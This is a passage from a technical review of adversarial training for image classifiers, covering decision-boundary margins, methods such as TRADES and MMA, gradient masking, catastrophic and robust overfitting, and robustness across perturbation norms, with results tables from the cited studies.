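$$\log\!\Big(1+\exp\big(-\lVert w\rVert\,(y\,d(x)-\varepsilon)\big)\Big).$$

Weight decay controls ‖w‖, which rescales the loss, while adversarial training shifts the data relative to the loss. Either method can straighten a boundary by keeping most points off the flat part of the loss, so that moving the boundary further from those points still lowers the loss.

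Galloway and colleagues prefer weight decay, mainly because adversarial training shifts every point by the same amount, however close the point is to the boundary. If ε is larger than most points' distances to the boundary, the attack puts almost all the data on the wrong side and training becomes unstable. If the boundary is already good, a large ε produces images that really belong to the other class. They argue that ε should depend on each image's distance from the average of its class, or should at least shrink during training.

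Galloway and colleagues also dispute a claim by Goodfellow and colleagues that the penalty in adversarial training fades once the classifier is right by a wide margin. They argue that this happens only if ε is small enough for the classifier to be confidently right on the attacked images. They tested this with logistic regression on handwritten 3s and 7s, at an L∞ budget of 0.25. Training on FGSM examples always converged to the same weights, whether it started from random weights or from the difference between the average 3 and the average 7. Adding moderate weight decay made no difference.

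| Training of the logistic regression | Clean error | Error under FGSM, ε = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (the 2014 result) | 1.6% | 99% |
| L2 weight decay, starting from the class averages | 4% | 59% |
| L2 weight decay, random start | about 4% | 64% |
| L1 weight decay, random start | about 4% | 43% |
| FGSM examples | about 4% | about 29% |

At the same clean error, FGSM training left about half as many errors under FGSM as L2 weight decay did. L1 weight decay came closer to FGSM training, as expected, because L1 is the dual of the attack's norm. A much stronger L1 penalty lowered the error under attack to 25%, but Galloway and colleagues used this result to warn against judging a defence by a single number. They also thought many of the attacked digits were ambiguous even to people, so some of the remaining errors may be reasonable answers.

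Their case for weight decay therefore relies on a different attack. They found the pixels where the FGSM-trained model had its most positive and most negative weights, and set those pixels to the maximum value. Changing about 20 of the 784 pixels made the model no better than guessing. The ordinary model withstood this attack but not FGSM, and the model with L2 weight decay was reasonably robust to both.

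The dual norm suggests why. An L∞ attacker's effect is proportional to the sum of the absolute weights, so training against that attacker favours a few large weights over many small ones. An attacker who can change only a few pixels can then target the ones with large weights. Adversarial training moved the boundary away from the data in L∞ but left it close, or brought it closer, in L0.

*On Adversarial Robustness of Small vs Large Batch Training* (2019) overstates this work's result for deep networks by citing it as showing that weight decay alone can make a network more robust than adversarial training does. The small CIFAR-10 network that Galloway and colleagues recommended was trained with both. Weight decay usually added 3 to 6 points to its accuracy under PGD at budgets below 16/255. The much larger adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues was still more accurate under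 L∞ attacks up to a budget of about 40/255.

### A penalty on being near the boundary

Zhang and colleagues put the distance to the boundary into the training objective. They separated the clean error from the boundary error, which is the share of images that are classified correctly but lie within ε of the boundary. They described this separation as a "formal justification for the existence of adversarial examples". But it holds for every classifier by definition, so it doesn't explain why the boundary is close.

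Gradient descent can't minimise the boundary error directly, because a count of images has no useful gradient. Their method, TRADES, uses a smooth substitute:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[L\big(f(x),y\big)+\frac1\lambda\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}L\big(f(x),f(x+\delta)\big)\Big].$$

The term with the label y rewards accuracy on clean images. The other term penalises differences between the network's outputs on an image and on an attacked copy, regardless of the label, which pushes the boundary away from the image. The factor 1/λ sets the balance between the two terms, whereas standard adversarial training combines both aims in a single loss.

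Zhang and colleagues varied this factor for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 0.031, about 8/255. The boundary error is the clean accuracy minus the robust accuracy.

| 1/λ | Clean error | Boundary error | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.7% | 64.8% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 13.0% | 42.3% | 44.7% |
| 5 | 18.3% | 31.1% | 50.6% |

Raising the factor from 0.1 to 5 cut the boundary error by 33.7 points, but robust accuracy rose by only 24.1 points because clean error rose by 9.6. In net terms, more than a quarter of the reduction in boundary error came from additional clean errors rather than from correct predictions becoming robust.

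In one artificial example, a classifier can keep its boundary away from the data only by failing to separate the classes. Suppose that inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and that the correct label alternates every ε. A perfect classifier has a boundary within ε of every point, so an attacker who can move inputs by ε always succeeds. A classifier that labels everything positive has no boundary and therefore no boundary error, but half of its answers are wrong.

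The NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge provided some evidence that TRADES moves the boundary further from the data than other defences do. It ranked defences by the average L2 change that attackers needed to fool them. The TRADES entry came first out of about 2,000, with a distance 11.41% larger than the runner-up's. However, the attackers saw only the predicted labels, so these distances are probably larger than the true margins.

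Later researchers adopted the idea and modified the penalty. *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (2024) describes closeness to the boundary as "one reason for the existence of adversarial samples". It also notes a problem with TRADES, which pulls the outputs for the clean and attacked images together even when the network has misclassified the clean one. The MART method treats misclassified images separately.

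### A separate budget for each image

The complaint about a fixed budget led to methods that measure each image's margin during training. In *MMA Training*, Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018) first worked out when ordinary adversarial training increases the margin. If an image is 2 units from the boundary and the budget is 5, the attacked image is well past the boundary. Lowering the loss there may push the boundary away from the original image, but it may also just flatten the loss on the far side while the boundary moves to 1 unit from the original image.

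They proved that the effect depends on how the budget compares with the margin. If the two are equal, adversarial training directly increases the margin. If the budget is smaller, it increases a lower bound on the margin. If the budget is larger, it increases only an upper bound, so the margin itself may shrink. A fixed budget therefore guarantees least for images very close to the boundary, which most need a larger margin. The proof uses a loss based on the difference between the correct class's score and the highest other score.

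Max-Margin Adversarial (MMA) training replaces the fixed budget with an estimate of each image's margin. For each correctly classified image, it runs PGD and then searches along the resulting direction for the point where the label changes. Lowering the loss at the nearest such point increases the margin if the step is small enough. Images with margins above a chosen limit drop out of this part of the loss, and misclassified images get the ordinary loss.

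Ding and colleagues tracked the L2 margins of 500 CIFAR-10 training images during adversarial training and MMA training. Both methods raised the average margin. At the end of training, 37.8% of the images had a margin below 0.05 after adversarial training with a budget of 2.5, compared with 20.4% after MMA training. Some of the other images ended up with margins above 2.5. They concluded that adversarial training enlarges the margins of easy images and "gives up" on hard ones. However, their definition gives a misclassified image a margin of zero, so the 37.8% includes misclassified training images. The budget of 2.5 was also five times the L2 budget of 0.5 that Ilyas and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, which probably increased the share of images with margins below 0.05.

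A further experiment by Ding and colleagues supports the analysis. Adversarial training at a fixed L∞ budget of 24/255 failed, with 10.9% clean accuracy on ten classes. When they instead increased the budget from zero to 24/255 over the first 50 passes through the data, clean accuracy was 58.4% and accuracy against attacks of size 8/255 was 41.1%. Galloway and colleagues were right that a large fixed budget can prevent learning, but they advised shrinking the budget, whereas gradually increasing it solved the problem here.

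### How the boundary moves in a single step

Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*, measured the movement itself. Let φ be the score of the correct class minus the highest other score, so that the boundary is where φ = 0, and let x̂ be the boundary point nearest to an image. If the weights θ change at a rate θ′, the image's margin changes at the rate

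$$\frac{\nabla_\theta\varphi(\hat x)\cdot\theta'}{\lVert\nabla_x\varphi(\hat x)\rVert_q},$$

where q is the dual of the norm used for the margin. The numerator is how fast the update raises φ at the old boundary point. Dividing by the input gradient converts this into a distance, just as dividing the score by its gradient gives an estimate of the margin.

They applied one step of adversarial training, at a budget of 8/255, to two partly trained CIFAR-10 networks, one with no robustness and one with a robust accuracy of 42%. Among the correctly classified images with margins below 8/255, the boundary moved towards 28.8% in the first network and 29.4% in the second, even though the update used those same images. The boundary moved away from most of the others.

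This shows that adversarial training doesn't push the boundary away from every vulnerable image at once, but the measurement covers only single steps. The boundary may move closer to an image in one step and away from it in the next, and any method that averages a loss over many images will sometimes reduce the loss on some while increasing it on others.

Xu and colleagues designed Dynamics-Aware Robust Training (DyART) to reduce the conflict. It adds a loss term that falls exponentially as an image's margin grows, so the smallest margins have the most influence on each update. Among images with margins below 4/255 in the network with no robustness, this cut the share that the boundary moved towards from 29.2% to 15.3%. At 8/255, the finished network's robustness was only 1.5 points higher than with standard adversarial training. This suggests that such conflicts are not a major obstacle,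 since nearly halving them would otherwise have produced a much larger gain.

### How far the boundary moves

Robust accuracies at several budgets show how the margins of the test images are distributed. Xu and colleagues used AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, to measure these accuracies for large CIFAR-10 networks. The table gives distances in L∞, and standard adversarial training used a budget of 8/255.

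| Share of test images with a margin above | Standard adversarial training | TRADES | MMA | DyART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean accuracy) | 85.7% | 82.9% | 83.2% | 85.6% |
| 2/255 | 79.1% | 77.7% | 74.2% | 79.2% |
| 4/255 | 71.2% | 70.7% | 64.4% | 71.7% |
| 8/255 | 53.2% | 54.3% | 44.0% | 54.7% |
| 12/255 | 32.9% | 36.7% | 26.5% | 35.7% |
| 16/255 | 16.1% | 21.6% | 13.8% | 20.8% |

After standard adversarial training, the median margin is about 9/255, counting misclassified images as zero. For the ordinary network that Crawford and colleagues tested, it is between 1/255 and 3/255. The networks and attacks differ, but the boundary is clearly several times further from a typical test image after adversarial training. These distances are upper limits, because a better attack could find a closer boundary point.

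Adversarial training moves the boundary unevenly. About a third of the test images are on the correct side of the boundary but still closer to it than the training budget, while 16% have a margin more than twice the budget. Some of the larger margins may be a disadvantage. According to Xu and colleagues, Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2022) improved robust training by reducing an "unwarranted increase in the margin along adversarial directions".

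Methods that directly target the margin changed this distribution less than one might expect. MMA training, designed to enlarge margins, did worse than standard adversarial training at every budget in the table. In the original experiments by Ding and colleagues, it had been slightly better at 8/255 (47.2% against 46.5%) and clearly better at 16/255 (18.9% against 12.3%). The later comparison used a different network, a stronger baseline and stronger attacks. MART, which corrects the apparent fault in TRADES, reached 52.9% at 8/255, slightly below TRADES itself. Using a fixed budget therefore doesn't seem to be the main reason so many images remain close to the boundary.

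A typical margin of 9/255 is also small in absolute terms, since people hardly notice a change of that size. To fool an untilted linear classifier, an attacker has to make the image look like the other class, which takes a much larger change. Standard adversarial training at the usual budget moves the boundary further from the data, but not nearly that far.

### Which directions it moves in

A margin measures the distance to the decision boundary only in the most vulnerable direction. Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, measured the distance in many separate groups of directions. They split images into spatial frequencies, where low frequencies are broad patches of light and colour and high frequencies are fine detail. Within each narrow band of frequencies, they looked for the smallest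 L2 change that altered the network's label.

They first tested how to interpret such distances on artificial data with 100 dimensions, only one of which predicted the label. In a network that classified this data perfectly, the median distance to the boundary was 2.5 along the useful direction and 12.4 when the attacker could use only the other 99. A short distance therefore indicates a direction that the network uses to tell the classes apart.

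In ordinary ImageNet and MNIST networks, the boundary was close to the data in low-frequency directions and far from it in high-frequency ones. On CIFAR-10, the distances were more even across frequencies. When Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues swapped the low and high frequencies in the MNIST and ImageNet images and trained new networks, the pattern roughly reversed, which shows that it came mostly from the data.

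The ImageNet result fits poorly with the idea that overfitting tilts the boundary along directions in which the data hardly vary. Natural images vary much less in high frequencies than in low ones, so a boundary tilted that way should be closest in the high frequencies. However, frequency bands divide the directions coarsely. A low-frequency band can still contain patterns that hardly vary among real photographs, and the boundary may be close along those.

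Adversarial training moved the ImageNet boundary furthest in the high frequencies. The ordinary network's boundary was already much further away there than the training attack could reach, so the attack can't have pushed it outwards directly. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues attribute the shift to the way networks respond to missing information. A network they trained on CIFAR-10 images with the high frequencies removed became insensitive to those frequencies. A few extra passes on the filtered images had the same effect on a network that had already had ordinary training. They argue that adversarial training works through this tendency, since a small change to the training images in some directions can make a network suddenly insensitive in others.

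This fits the view that adversarial training stops a network from relying on certain features better than it fits the view that the boundary moves away from each image by ε. If a network no longer uses a pattern, the boundary moves much farther than ε along that direction. Along the directions the network still needs to tell the classes apart, the boundary has to stay between the classes, and how far it can move depends on how much those patterns differ between classes.

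## Whether the protection extends beyond the training points and the training attack

Adversarial training lowers the loss on altered copies of a finite set of images, all made by one attack in one norm. Robust accuracy on test images shows that some of the protection extends beyond the training set, but the protection can still fail around unseen images, against a different attack, or in another norm. Researchers have largely fixed the failures caused by shortcuts in the training attack, but others follow from the method itself.

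### Training against a single gradient step

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, trained Inception v3, a deep image classifier, on ImageNet photographs that FGSM had altered. The attack raised the trained network's accuracy on test images, from 76.6% on clean images to 88.7% on images that FGSM had changed by up to 8/255.

They called this effect label leaking. FGSM follows the gradient of the loss for the correct label, so its change to the input depends on that label, and they argued that the network learns to infer the label from the change. When they trained and tested with a single-step attack that targets the least likely class and never uses the correct label, accuracy under attack was 73.4%, below the clean accuracy of 77.3%. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports label leaking even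 without the correct labels. It offers the simpler explanation that, after single-step training, a step in the attack direction can lower the loss instead of raising it.

Training on the least-likely-class attack, which does not use the correct label, did not make the network robust. At a budget of 8/255, it raised accuracy under that attack from 27.2% to 74.5%, but accuracy under an iterative version of the attack was 3.0%, compared with 1.8% for an ordinary network.

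Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, explained why. The worst-case loss around an image can be split into two parts:

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}L(x+\delta)=L(x+\delta_{\text{single step}})+\text{gap}.$$

Single-step training lowers only the first part. A network can lower that part by becoming robust, which also keeps the gap small, or by curving the loss so sharply around each image that one gradient step finds only weak changes, which leaves the gap large. The training loss can be equally low in both cases. The second solution is called gradient masking, and measurements show that it occurred in a network that Kurakin and colleagues had trained. The table uses the single-step least-likely-class attack, with a budget of 16/256 for the error rates.

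| Measurement on ImageNet | Ordinary Inception v3 | After single-step adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Average size of the input gradient | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Loss from the single-step attack, as a share of the loss from an iterative attack | 19% | 7% |
| Error under the single-step attack | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| Error when a random step comes first | 80.0% | 64.8% |
| Error on examples made for another network, Inception v4 | 43.8% | 36.3% |

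A small random step before the gradient step more than doubled the error of the adversarially trained network. It worked better than two gradient steps, which gave an error of 58.3%, so the gradients at the images were less useful to an attacker than a random direction. Examples made with this network's gradients were also weaker against other networks, so training had weakened the attack itself as well as changing how the network responded to it.

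On the view that adversarial training penalises sensitivity, single-step training should have shrunk the input gradient. In the first row the gradient grew instead, because the loss had become non-linear within the perturbation budget, which made the penalty ineffective.

Tramèr and colleagues proposed adding adversarial examples made for other, fixed networks to the training data, because the network being trained can't weaken those examples. For Inception v3, this lowered the worst error across a set of transferred attacks from 40.8% to 33.4%, while clean error rose from 22.0% to 24.2%. Iterative attacks that used the network's own weights still succeeded about as often as before. The method therefore protects against attackers who have to work from a different network, but doesn't produce a larger margin.

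### Catastrophic overfitting

Iterative attacks avoid the problem but make training several times slower. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, found that a single step can work if it starts from a random point within the budget. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and tested it with 50 steps of PGD from 10 random starts. The table also gives the typical L2 length of the training perturbation as a share of the maximum the budget allows, calculated from a formula that Andriushchenko and Flammarion later derived.

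| Training attack | Typical length of the change | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step of 8/255 from the image | 100% | 85.2% | 0.0% | 12 minutes |
| One step of 8/255 from a random start | 82% | 85.3% | 44.0% | 12 minutes |
| One step of 10/255 from a random start | 89% | 83.8% | 46.1% | 12 minutes |
| One step of 16/255 from a random start | 100% | 86.1% | 0.0% | 12 minutes |
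| Seven steps of PGD | not calculated | 82.5% | 50.7% | 69 minutes |

Two of the single-step runs ended with no robustness at all. Both had been robust earlier in training and then lost it abruptly, a failure Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting. Accuracy under PGD falls to zero on the training images too, so the network has overfitted to the training attack rather than to the images. Stopping just before the collapse saved part of the robustness but left clean accuracy much lower. For the run without a random start, stopping early gave 38.9% accuracy under PGD and 71.1% on clean images.

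Wong and colleagues suggested that random starts help by making the training examples more varied. Without a random start, FGSM changes every pixel value by the full budget or not at all, so the training examples include no smaller changes. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this explanation in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) by moving every PGD example to a corner of the permitted box, which removes the same variety. Robust accuracy was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for ordinary PGD training, so variety isn't what prevents the collapse.

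They attributed the benefit to shorter perturbations, since a linear approximation is more accurate over a shorter distance. For a random start and a step of size α, the typical L2 length is

$$\sqrt n\,\sqrt{-\frac{\alpha^3}{6\varepsilon}+\frac{\alpha^2}{2}+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{3}} .$$

With α = 2ε, the perturbation has the full length, ε√n, and the run collapsed. With α = 1.25ε, it has 0.89 of the full length, or about 7/255 per pixel value. FGSM with a step of 7/255 and no random start should then work equally well. With early stopping in both runs, it reached 45.4% robust accuracy, against 45.6% for the random start.

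### How the linear approximation breaks down

FGSM finds the worst case when the input gradient is the same everywhere within the budget. Andriushchenko and Flammarion used gradient alignment to measure how close a network comes to this. Gradient alignment is the average cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point in the box around it. A value of 1 means the gradients point the same way, and 0 means they are perpendicular.

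They tracked FGSM training of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. For about 23 passes through the data, the loss under PGD was never more than 5% above the loss under FGSM. Then, within one pass, gradient alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05. Accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. Training had reached the solution with a large gap, in which the network classifies most FGSM examples correctly but misclassifies other points in the same box.

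The same collapse happened in a one-layer network with only four filters, small patterns of weights that the network applies at every position in the image. One filter had become an edge detector, which strongly amplifies fine noise, and its weights kept growing. Setting its weights to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71.

One filter can have this effect because the ReLU lets it contribute to the input gradient only at positions where its output is positive. For a single filter with equal outgoing weights, the cosine between the gradients at two images is the number of positions active in both, divided by the square root of the product of the numbers active in each. If the filter is active at 10 of 1,000 positions in the clean image, and slight noise activates it at 500, the cosine is at most 10/√5,000, or 0.14. The gradient at the clean image is then a poor guide to the gradient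 a short distance away.

FGSM training works at first because networks start out nearly linear at this scale. With random starting weights, the ResNet-18 had a gradient alignment of 0.85, and a theorem for wide one-layer networks guarantees at least 0.5. Andriushchenko and Flammarion could not trace the collapse to particular filters in deep networks, so the small network shows only that one filter can be enough to cause it.

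### Repairs for single-step training

Their method, GradAlign, adds a penalty of 1 minus the cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point nearby. Unlike a gradient penalty, it ignores the gradient's size and penalises only changes in its direction. Training with FGSM lowers the slope of the loss, and GradAlign keeps the loss close enough to linear for the slope to predict the worst case. The experiments with gradient and curvature penalties suggested that both properties matter.

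GradAlign prevented the collapse on CIFAR-10 at budgets up to 32/255 and over 200 passes through the data. Random starts worked only up to 9/255, and at 10/255 the network had no robustness. Below about 6/255, every method performed almost equally well, as one would expect if the failure comes from using a linear formula over too long a distance. The penalty makes FGSM training three times slower because computing it requires the derivative of a derivative. Ten-step PGD needs eleven gradient computations per batch and FGSM needs two, so GradAlign keeps only part of FGSM's speed advantage.

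Random starts also fail if training goes on long enough. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that random starts delayed the collapse from the 20th pass to the 70th. It instead starts each attack from earlier perturbations, which makes the examples stronger. In *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation* (2022), adding noise to the image itself was enough to prevent the collapse. The paper attributes the benefit to a more linear loss around the data, not to the extra variety.

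*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes training examples whose loss falls when the attack is supposed to raise it. The 2017 work on label leaking had reported the same behaviour. A few such examples appear before the collapse, so they may serve as a warning sign, and a penalty that discourages them prevents the collapse with negligible extra computation.

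Researchers still disagree about the underlying cause. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the FGSM perturbation to a backdoor trigger, a planted pattern that makes a network give a chosen answer. One of its repairs limits unusually large weights, which is consistent with the finding that a single filter's weights kept growing. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) also attributes the problem to the weights. *SORA* (2026) sorts the many existing variants into families, including added noise and adaptive step sizes, and *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) proposes a common basis for comparing them.

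Catastrophic overfitting is an engineering fault that comes from solving the inner maximisation problem badly. Using enough attack steps avoids it at the usual perturbation budget, although two-step PGD also collapsed at larger budgets. Single-step training is still prone to it without one of these repairs.

Gradient masking is harder to rule out, because it can also affect training methods that use several attack steps. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a preprint that reviews work on testing defences, cites a 2025 finding by Li and colleagues that TRADES masks gradients under some combinations of batch size, learning rate and penalty strength. It also reports that when Croce and Hein tested more than 50 published defences with AutoAttack in 2020, robust accuracy was lower than first reported in all but one case, often by more than 10 points. Stronger tests have made masking easier to detect,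 but researchers still need to run them on each new training method.

### Robust overfitting

Adversarial training can solve the inner problem well and still fail to protect new images. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that during multi-step adversarial training, robust accuracy keeps rising on the training images but peaks and then declines on test images. They called this robust overfitting. It develops gradually, whereas catastrophic overfitting takes about one pass through the training data. It is also overfitting in the usual sense, because the network keeps improving on the training images.

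The two failures need different repairs. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained with GradAlign for more than 30 passes, the network did not collapse, but it became slightly less robust on test images. GradAlign keeps the loss nearly linear within the box around each training point, which doesn't help if the network has memorised where those boxes are.

*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) compares a network at its most robust with the same network at the end of training, focusing on the test images that lost their protection in between. The final network still classifies most of these images correctly when they are unaltered, but its accuracy falls steeply as the attack grows. The boundary has therefore moved back towards the images without crossing most of them. The paper proposes that this happens because the network still uses the robust pattern but has also memorised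 noise from the training images, which an attacker can use to override that pattern.

This resembles the overfitting that Tanay and Griffin described in linear classifiers, but it happens during the training meant to move the boundary away from the data. A regulariser aimed at adversarial directions therefore still needs additional regularisation.

*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) explains the decline through features that several classes share. Networks learn these features during the robust phase, lose them as they overfit, and have almost none left after catastrophic overfitting. The two explanations are compatible if networks start to lower the training loss by memorising noise instead of using shared features. But a correlation with the stage of training doesn't establish that losing the features causes the decline.

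The simplest fix is early stopping, which means attacking a separate set of images during training and keeping the version of the network that did best on them. This works well enough that Rice and colleagues found well-tuned PGD training better than several newer methods, as Andriushchenko and Flammarion note. Early stopping avoids the decline, but the network can't benefit from further training.

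Adversarial weight perturbation tries to remove the cause. Before each update, it shifts the weights slightly in the direction that raises the loss on the attacked images, and then computes the update from there. By the same first-order argument as for inputs, a shift of size γ adds approximately

$$\gamma\,\lVert\nabla_\theta L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\rVert$$

to the loss. This penalises sensitivity to the weights in addition to sensitivity to the image, and favours solutions that do not depend on finely tuned weights. Memorising individual images tends to require such tuning.

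*GRAPE* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) builds on this work by combining a similar stabilising method with a network that starts small and gains units during training. On CIFAR-10 at the usual perturbation budget, its accuracy under 20-step PGD was 56.9%, compared with 51.7% for an adversarially trained ResNet-18, with about the same computation and 21% fewer weights. A version that ended with exactly the ResNet-18 architecture reached 56.5%, so the network's final shape accounts for little of the gain. Both versions use stabilisation and gradual growth, so comparing them with plain adversarial training does not separate the two effects. Twenty-step PGD is also a weaker test than AutoAttack.

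Another repair is to add images from a generative model, which makes memorising a fixed set less rewarding.

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) argues that many earlier fixes are heuristics and that the problem lies in the training objective. In standard training, the attacker maximises the same smooth loss that the network minimises, although the attacker's aim is to change the label. The paper instead has the attacker try to raise a wrong class's score above the correct one's, while the network still minimises the smooth loss. It reports in one passage that this eliminates robust overfitting and in another that it mitigates it. If the result holds widely, much of the decline comes from the choice of loss rather than the limited number of images.

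Theory also suggests the decline isn't inevitable. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) studies a two-layer version of the vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. The network's worst-case training loss can fall almost to zero while its robust test error stays small, if the signal is strong enough relative to the noise and the budget is not too large. Robust overfitting is therefore largely manageable, but the repairs raise peak robust test accuracy much less than adversarial training itself does.

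### How little of the surroundings the training covers

*On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) gives a geometric reason why protecting training images need not protect other images. Adversarial training protects a ball around each training image, but a robust classifier must be correct everywhere within ε of the data manifold. The paper proves that the balls cover this neighbourhood very inefficiently when the manifold has far fewer dimensions than the space around it.

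The reason is already visible for a flat sheet and L2 balls. A ball of radius ε around a sample reaches points at height h above the sheet only if they lie within

$$\sqrt{\varepsilon^2-h^2}$$

of the sample, measured along the sheet. At the height of the sheet itself this is the full ε. At 90% of the maximum height it is 0.44ε, and at 99% it is 0.14ε. The number of samples needed to cover a k-dimensional sheet grows as the k-th power of 1 over this distance. With 10 dimensions, protecting everything up to 90% of the height takes about 4,000 times as many samples as covering the sheet, and going up to 99% takes about 300 million times as many.

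In a high-dimensional space, nearly all of the neighbourhood is close to its outer edge. Suppose that the sheet has 10 dimensions in the 3,072-dimensional space of CIFAR-10 images, with one sample in every cell of side ε. If Vₙ is the volume of an n-dimensional ball of radius 1, the balls fill at most a share

$$\frac{V_n}{V_{n-k}}\approx\Big(\frac{2\pi}{n}\Big)^{k/2}$$

of the neighbourhood, which is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴. Real training sets are far sparser than that. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, which in 10 dimensions is equivalent to a grid with between two and three samples along each direction.

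An attacker doesn't choose points at random, so this share is not a success rate. But attackers tend to use the whole budget, and Shamir and colleagues found that attackers' changes point mostly off the manifold, where coverage is lowest.

The argument shows that the training objective leaves the boundary unconstrained almost everywhere near the data, but the boundary can still be in the right place. A nearest-neighbour classifier is one example. If both classes lie on the same flat sheet, the squared distance from a point at height h above the sheet to a sample is h² plus the squared distance along the sheet. Since h² is the same for every sample, the nearest sample doesn't change as the point moves straight away from the sheet. The classifier therefore extends its labels outwards correctly, even though the samples don't cover the surrounding space.

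Neural networks have no such built-in rule, but they do protect some points beyond the training set. A budget of 8/255 is much smaller than the difference between two photographs, so test images generally fall outside the training boxes. Even so, standard adversarial training protected just over half of the test images in the comparison by Xu and colleagues. How well a network protects points between the boxes depends on its architecture, its other regularisers and its data.

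This limit follows from the method, and better attacks can't remove it. In its summary of the theory, *Does Order Matter* (2026) similarly notes that robust learning can require much more labelled data than ordinary learning, even in simple problems, and that the guarantees get worse with dimension unless the data have additional structure.

### Protection in other norms

Protection against changes in one norm guarantees protection against only small changes in another. Protection against every L∞ change of up to 8/255 guarantees protection against L2 changes only up to 0.031, because a longer change could fall entirely on one pixel value and exceed the L∞ budget. The L2 budget of 0.5 that Ilyas and colleagues used is about 16 times as large. Conversely, protection against every L2 change of up to 0.5 guarantees protection against L∞ changes only up to 0.5/√3072, or 2.3/255.

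Real networks do better than these guarantees. The network that Finlay and Oberman trained against L∞ attacks had an average L2 distance of 0.74 to the nearest adversarial example. But training against attacks in one norm can also make a model less robust in another. For example, FGSM training left a logistic regression more vulnerable to changes in a few pixels.

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that in a simple statistical problem, increasing robustness to one kind of change must reduce robustness to another. In a simplified example of how this can happen, each input has one strong value, which is 1 for the plus class and −1 for the minus class, and 1,000 weak values, which are all 0.1 for plus and −0.1 for minus.

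- An attacker with an L∞ budget of 0.2 can reverse every weak value but can only lower the strong one from 1 to 0.8. A classifier that uses the strong value alone is always right.
- An attacker with an L1 budget of 1.8 can reverse the sign of the strong value but can change the total of the weak ones, which is 100 or −100, by only 1.8. A classifier that uses the weak values alone is always right.

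No classifier can withstand both attackers. The first can turn a plus input into one with a strong value of 0.8 and weak values of −0.1, and the second can turn a minus input into the same one. Any label the classifier assigns to that input will be wrong for one of the two original inputs, so an attacker who may use either budget can limit its accuracy to 50%.

The example has the same structure as the feature account. Each norm makes some patterns brittle and leaves others robust, and adversarial training trains the network to rely on the patterns that are robust in the training norm. Protection transfers to another norm where those patterns are also robust in that norm. The theorem doesn't settle how much the two sets of robust patterns overlap in photographs, which is an empirical question.

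The obvious way to protect a network against attacks in several norms is to train on all of them at once. For each image, the procedure runs one attack per norm and trains either on the most damaging result or on all of them. With three norms, the attacks take roughly three times as long. Tramèr and Boneh found that the resulting networks were less robust in each norm than networks trained for that norm alone. On MNIST, training against L1, L2 and L∞ attacks together gave only about 50% accuracy, which they attributed to gradient masking. Better attacks can therefore recover the robustness lost because the inner attack failed again, but the rest of the loss reflects a real trade-off between norms.

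### Changes that training did not anticipate

An attacker need not keep changes small in any of these norms. Rotating a picture slightly or shifting its colours can change every pixel by a large amount while leaving the content obvious to a person. Kurakin and colleagues also found that single-step training with changes of one fixed size made networks robust only to changes of that size, so they drew a new size at random for each training image.

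The broadest test that Talluri reviews is MultiRobustBench, in which Dai and colleagues (2023) tested 16 defended networks against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. When the attacker could choose the most damaging of these 180 settings, accuracy was below random guessing, even for networks whose average across the settings had improved. This worst-case accuracy depends on how strong the strongest attacks are, because adding a setting can never raise it. The networks may therefore still have some protection against small changes of an unfamiliar kind.

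However, a network's average accuracy across attacks can be much higher than the share of images it classifies correctly under every attack. If it has 60% accuracy against each of three attacks, its average is 60%, but that share could be anywhere from 0% to 60%. Talluri tested leading CIFAR-10 defences and reports a gap of 23.5 points between average and worst-case robustness across several norms. That figure comes from a single-author preprint presenting his own testing software, so it needs independent confirmation.

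More recent work relies less on anticipating every attack. In continual robust training, which Dai and colleagues proposed in 2025, developers train the network further whenever a new type of attack appears. A penalty on changes in the network's scores helps it keep its protection against earlier attacks. According to Talluri, this improves retention across more than 100 combinations of attacks but does not guarantee protection against types not yet included in training.

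## How much vulnerability remains, and whether scale removes it

When Tanay and Griffin called the problem largely unresolved in 2018, the best adversarially trained networks classified fewer than half of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly under attack. The best networks now classify about three quarters correctly when the attack uses the same norm and perturbation limit as in training. Much of the gain came from more training images, larger networks and more computation, so one might expect further scaling to remove the remaining vulnerability.

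### How researchers measure robust accuracy

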